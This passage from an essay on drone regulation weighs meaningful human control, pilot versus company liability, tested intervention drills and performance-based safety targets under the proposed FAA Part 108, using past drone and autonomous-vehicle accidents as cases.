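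Operators may also deserve some of the blame. The operator in Tempe was looking at a phone, and the pilot near Nogales skipped a short checklist when there was no need to hurry. Elish accepts that operators' actions contributed to the accidents she studied, but argues that they receive a disproportionate share of the blame. Tempe supports her argument quite well, since prosecutors charged the operator and not Uber.

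Legal scholars and computer scientists have mostly responded by refining the idea of control. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that human oversight often fails for reasons outside the human's control, and that the law should assign responsibility according to how well each kind of set-up works, to avoid scapegoats. *Humans Outside the Loop*, a law journal article, goes further and proposes shifting liability from the people in the loop to those outside it. It argues that contracts and existing doctrine distance companies that create AI products from the harm those products cause.

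There is a reasonable case for leaving some responsibility with the pilot. ASTM's contributors describe responsibility as closely tied to authority. A pilot who is responsible for a flight has a strong reason, and usually the authority, to refuse a launch that a manager wants. If the law removed all of that responsibility, companies might also remove the authority to refuse. The sensible limit is to hold pilots responsible only for what they could have known and changed, which is hard to establish without evidence of what a competent pilot could have done at the same console.

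### Reasons and tracing on one delivery flight

Philosophers have tried to define control in a way that ties responsibility to real influence. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts from the theory that people are responsible for an action only if the process that leads to it responds to reasons and is their own. Somebody who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result, because they chose to rely on the coin. The paper extends this theory to actions that people carry out through machines and arrives at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

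The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. It must also be able to behave properly if the facts were different, so a good record isn't enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that told wolves from huskies without a mistake but turned out to be recognising the snow behind the wolves, so it would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf.

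The *tracing* condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for the system.

Consider a delivery drone hovering at 25 feet over a back garden, about to lower a package on a tether. A remote pilot supervises it from an office, with an "abort" command but no live picture. The drone's camera software is meant to hold the package back if somebody is underneath, and it detects people by their movement. The relevant reason here is simple, since nobody involved wants to lower a package onto a child. Tracking then depends on what the drone would do in different gardens:

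- If the garden were empty, it would lower the package.
- If a child ran across the lawn, it would wait.
- If a child sat still in a sandpit, it would lower the package.

The drone fails the tracking condition because it doesn't respond to the child in the sandpit, even if it has made 10,000 deliveries without hurting anyone. The pilot's abort command works, but it doesn't fix this because the pilot has no way of learning that the child is there. If a parent phoned in time, the pilot could send the drone home, and the system as a whole would then respond to the right reason. But the package would probably reach the ground before anyone answered the phone.

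The company could improve the software, or it could deliver only to a fenced pad that children can't reach. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly suggest separate lanes for automated cars that can't deal safely with cyclists. Changing the surroundings can therefore increase human control without giving the operator any new controls.

Tracing depends on who knows about the sandpit problem. Suppose the engineer knows that the software misses people who sit still, but assumes that the pilot is watching and will answer for any accident. The pilot accepts responsibility for the flight, but was taught that the drone "detects people". Since neither of them has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility, the flight fails the tracing condition too. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between programmers and military commanders.

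Telling the pilot about the fault would close this gap if the pilot could act on it, for example by refusing deliveries to gardens without a pad. It would not make the software better at seeing the child. If the company kept flying, the drone would still fail the tracking condition, but somebody would have knowingly accepted the risk.

This account avoids several of the drafters' problems. It does not depend on manual controls, reaction times or even a pilot, and it allows someone to exercise control long before the flight.

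A requirement that drones respond to human reasons is very loose as a legal test. Somebody has to decide whose reasons count, which reasons are relevant and how reliably the system must respond to them, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that the answers vary with the setting. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, sets out to resolve an ambiguity in their framework so that designers can apply it. One uncertainty is whether the drone should follow the reasons its operators actually have, such as finishing the round on time, or the ones they ought to have.

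Meaningful human control, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define it, doesn't guarantee safety. They give the example of a commander who knows that a weapon can't follow the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain a military advantage. The weapon is under meaningful human control, but the attack is a crime. A regulator who adopted this definition would still need separate rules on how much risk a flight may impose.

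### Keep a pilot with direct control

The most traditional proposal is to require a pilot who can steer the drone. Operators who rely on skilled pilots defended this in their comments on Part 108. It is less clear whether the unions and associations of airline and private pilots support it, because their main complaints were about collision avoidance and training. TTD, a federation of 39 transport unions, endorsed the airline pilots' comments and called for better protection of commercial planes and emergency aircraft.

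The best argument for a pilot is that nobody can program a drone for every situation. The FAA credits pilots with managing failures and conditions that neither the designer nor the operator foresaw. There is also a legal argument. According to ASTM, general US flight rules let only the pilot in command, not the company, break a rule to deal with an emergency in flight. If a drone has no pilot, there might be nobody legally allowed to send it into restricted airspace to avoid a school.

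That is a good reason to keep someone in charge, but a weaker reason to give that person manual controls. ASTM's contributors distinguish control authority, which concerns flying the aircraft, from command authority, which concerns decisions about the flight. A pilot could lose control authority but keep command authority. They also ask whether a pilot could exercise command in advance by configuring how the drone should respond to events, though this would only cover events that someone had anticipated.

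The main objection to a rule requiring direct control is that people are bad at stepping into an emergency at the last minute, as Elish says in summarizing the human-factors evidence. Supervising ten drones makes it harder still. Such a rule could leave the public relying on a takeover that will rarely succeed, and the pilot held responsible when it fails.

### Test whether the intervention works

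A regulator could instead make companies prove that their people and software, working together, deal with problems in time. Crootof and colleagues favour regulating the whole human-machine system, and draw on the regulation of railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. Duquette wants the FAA to examine and certify supervisors and flight coordinators. According to DroneXL, the training company Pilot Institute similarly objected that US aircraft dispatchers need 200 hours of approved training and a certificate, while the proposal sets no comparable standard for coordinators.

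Pilot certificates test the person, but a good test would cover the person at the console with the usual number of drones. A major advantage of such a test is that it would allow any method of intervention. One company could keep its joysticks and another could use a "descend" button, as long as their pilots did well with them.

The difficulty is measuring rare failures. Suppose a regulator wants to be 95% confident that pilots miss fewer than 5% of the emergencies that need them to act. If they miss none, 59 test emergencies are enough, because pilots who really missed 5% would have less than a 5% chance of handling 59 in a row. Showing that they miss fewer than 1% takes 299 emergencies without a miss. Pilots in a test also know that something is about to go wrong, and Boeing's simulator tests showed how misleading a simplified emergency can be. The FAA concedes that traditional methods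 for assessing failures don't consider the range of pilot behaviour.

Companies could get more realistic results by occasionally adding a simulated drone to a pilot's real fleet without warning. Anzen's trials already mixed real and simulated aircraft. If 50 pilots each faced one simulated emergency a week, a company would reach 299 emergencies in six weeks. A real drone might need help while the pilot is handling a simulated one, so the station would have to cancel the exercise as soon as a real alert arrived.

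### Regulate the operating company and its results

The most radical option is to replace the requirement for human control with a safety target that the company must meet. The proposed Part 108 does this only in part, because it would still prescribe equipment and methods. Badgi supports performance-based rules and thinks shifting responsibility from the pilot to the company better reflects how commercial drone programmes work.

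The argument for holding the company responsible is that it makes most of the decisions that matter, including the choice of software, routes, weather limits and number of drones per pilot. ASTM's contributors compare software to maintenance. An airline can pay another firm to overhaul an engine but is still responsible for the work, and they think it logical for an operator to be responsible for its software too. The contributors include people from Wing and from Wisk, which develops self-flying air taxis, so the industry has an interest in the question, although this answer puts the burden on companies like theirs.

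Accidents are too rare for regulators to tell quickly whether a company is safe. To be 95% confident that a fleet causes less than one death per million flight hours, a regulator would need about three million hours without a death. A company with 100 drones, the proposed permit limit for parcel delivery, would take a little over ten years to fly that many hours if every drone flew eight hours a day. By then the company would probably have replaced the drones' software several times.

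Regulators would therefore have to judge companies by near misses, lost links and failed interventions, which requires honest reports and enough inspectors. According to DroneXL, Pilot Institute recommended a Canadian approach, in which manufacturers compile operators' incident reports into an annual report for the regulator. Badgi favours performance rules but warns that routine BVLOS flights without enough inspection capacity, maintenance standards or enforcement authority could undermine public confidence. The FAA plans to create a specialised inspector workforce for drones, so it evidently also sees a need for inspection capacity.

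### The proposals and four accidents

The accidents described earlier give a rough idea of what each proposal might have changed:

| Accident | Pilot with direct control | Tested intervention | Company answers for results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nogales, 2006 | Already present | A console-switching drill would probably have exposed the missing training | Reports of 16 console lock-ups could have prompted action |
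| Tempe, 2018 | Already present | Unannounced checks might have caught the phone use | Uber would have had more reason to leave the emergency braking on |
| Goodwood, 2019 | Present until the link failed | A timed drill would have shown that the procedure was too slow | Too few flights to build up a record |
| Melbourne, 2023 | Impossible with 500 drones | A drill with rising wind might have shown that the pilot would miss it | Losing 427 drones was already a strong incentive |

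Direct control did not prevent any of the three crashes in which somebody had it. This is limited evidence against direct control, because successful takeovers are seldom investigated. The Dallas pilot's rescue in the wind is known only because a journalist wrote about it. Tests would probably have revealed something useful in all four cases, but only if they had covered the right thing. At Goodwood, a drill might have led Alauda to shorten its procedure without revealing the fault in the kill switch.

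A regulator could apply different proposals to different tasks. It could require tested intervention where a person has the time and information to help, such as calling drones home before a storm. Where a person has neither, as with the child in the sandpit, it could require the company to show that the software works safely without human help and to take responsibility if it fails. The hard cases are tasks where a person can help some of the time, such as avoiding a helicopter that appears on the screen only on some days. A company might then cite the pilot as a safeguard when applying for approval and blame the pilot after a crash. That would be harder if the company had to name, before the flight, the tasks for which it relies on the pilot.
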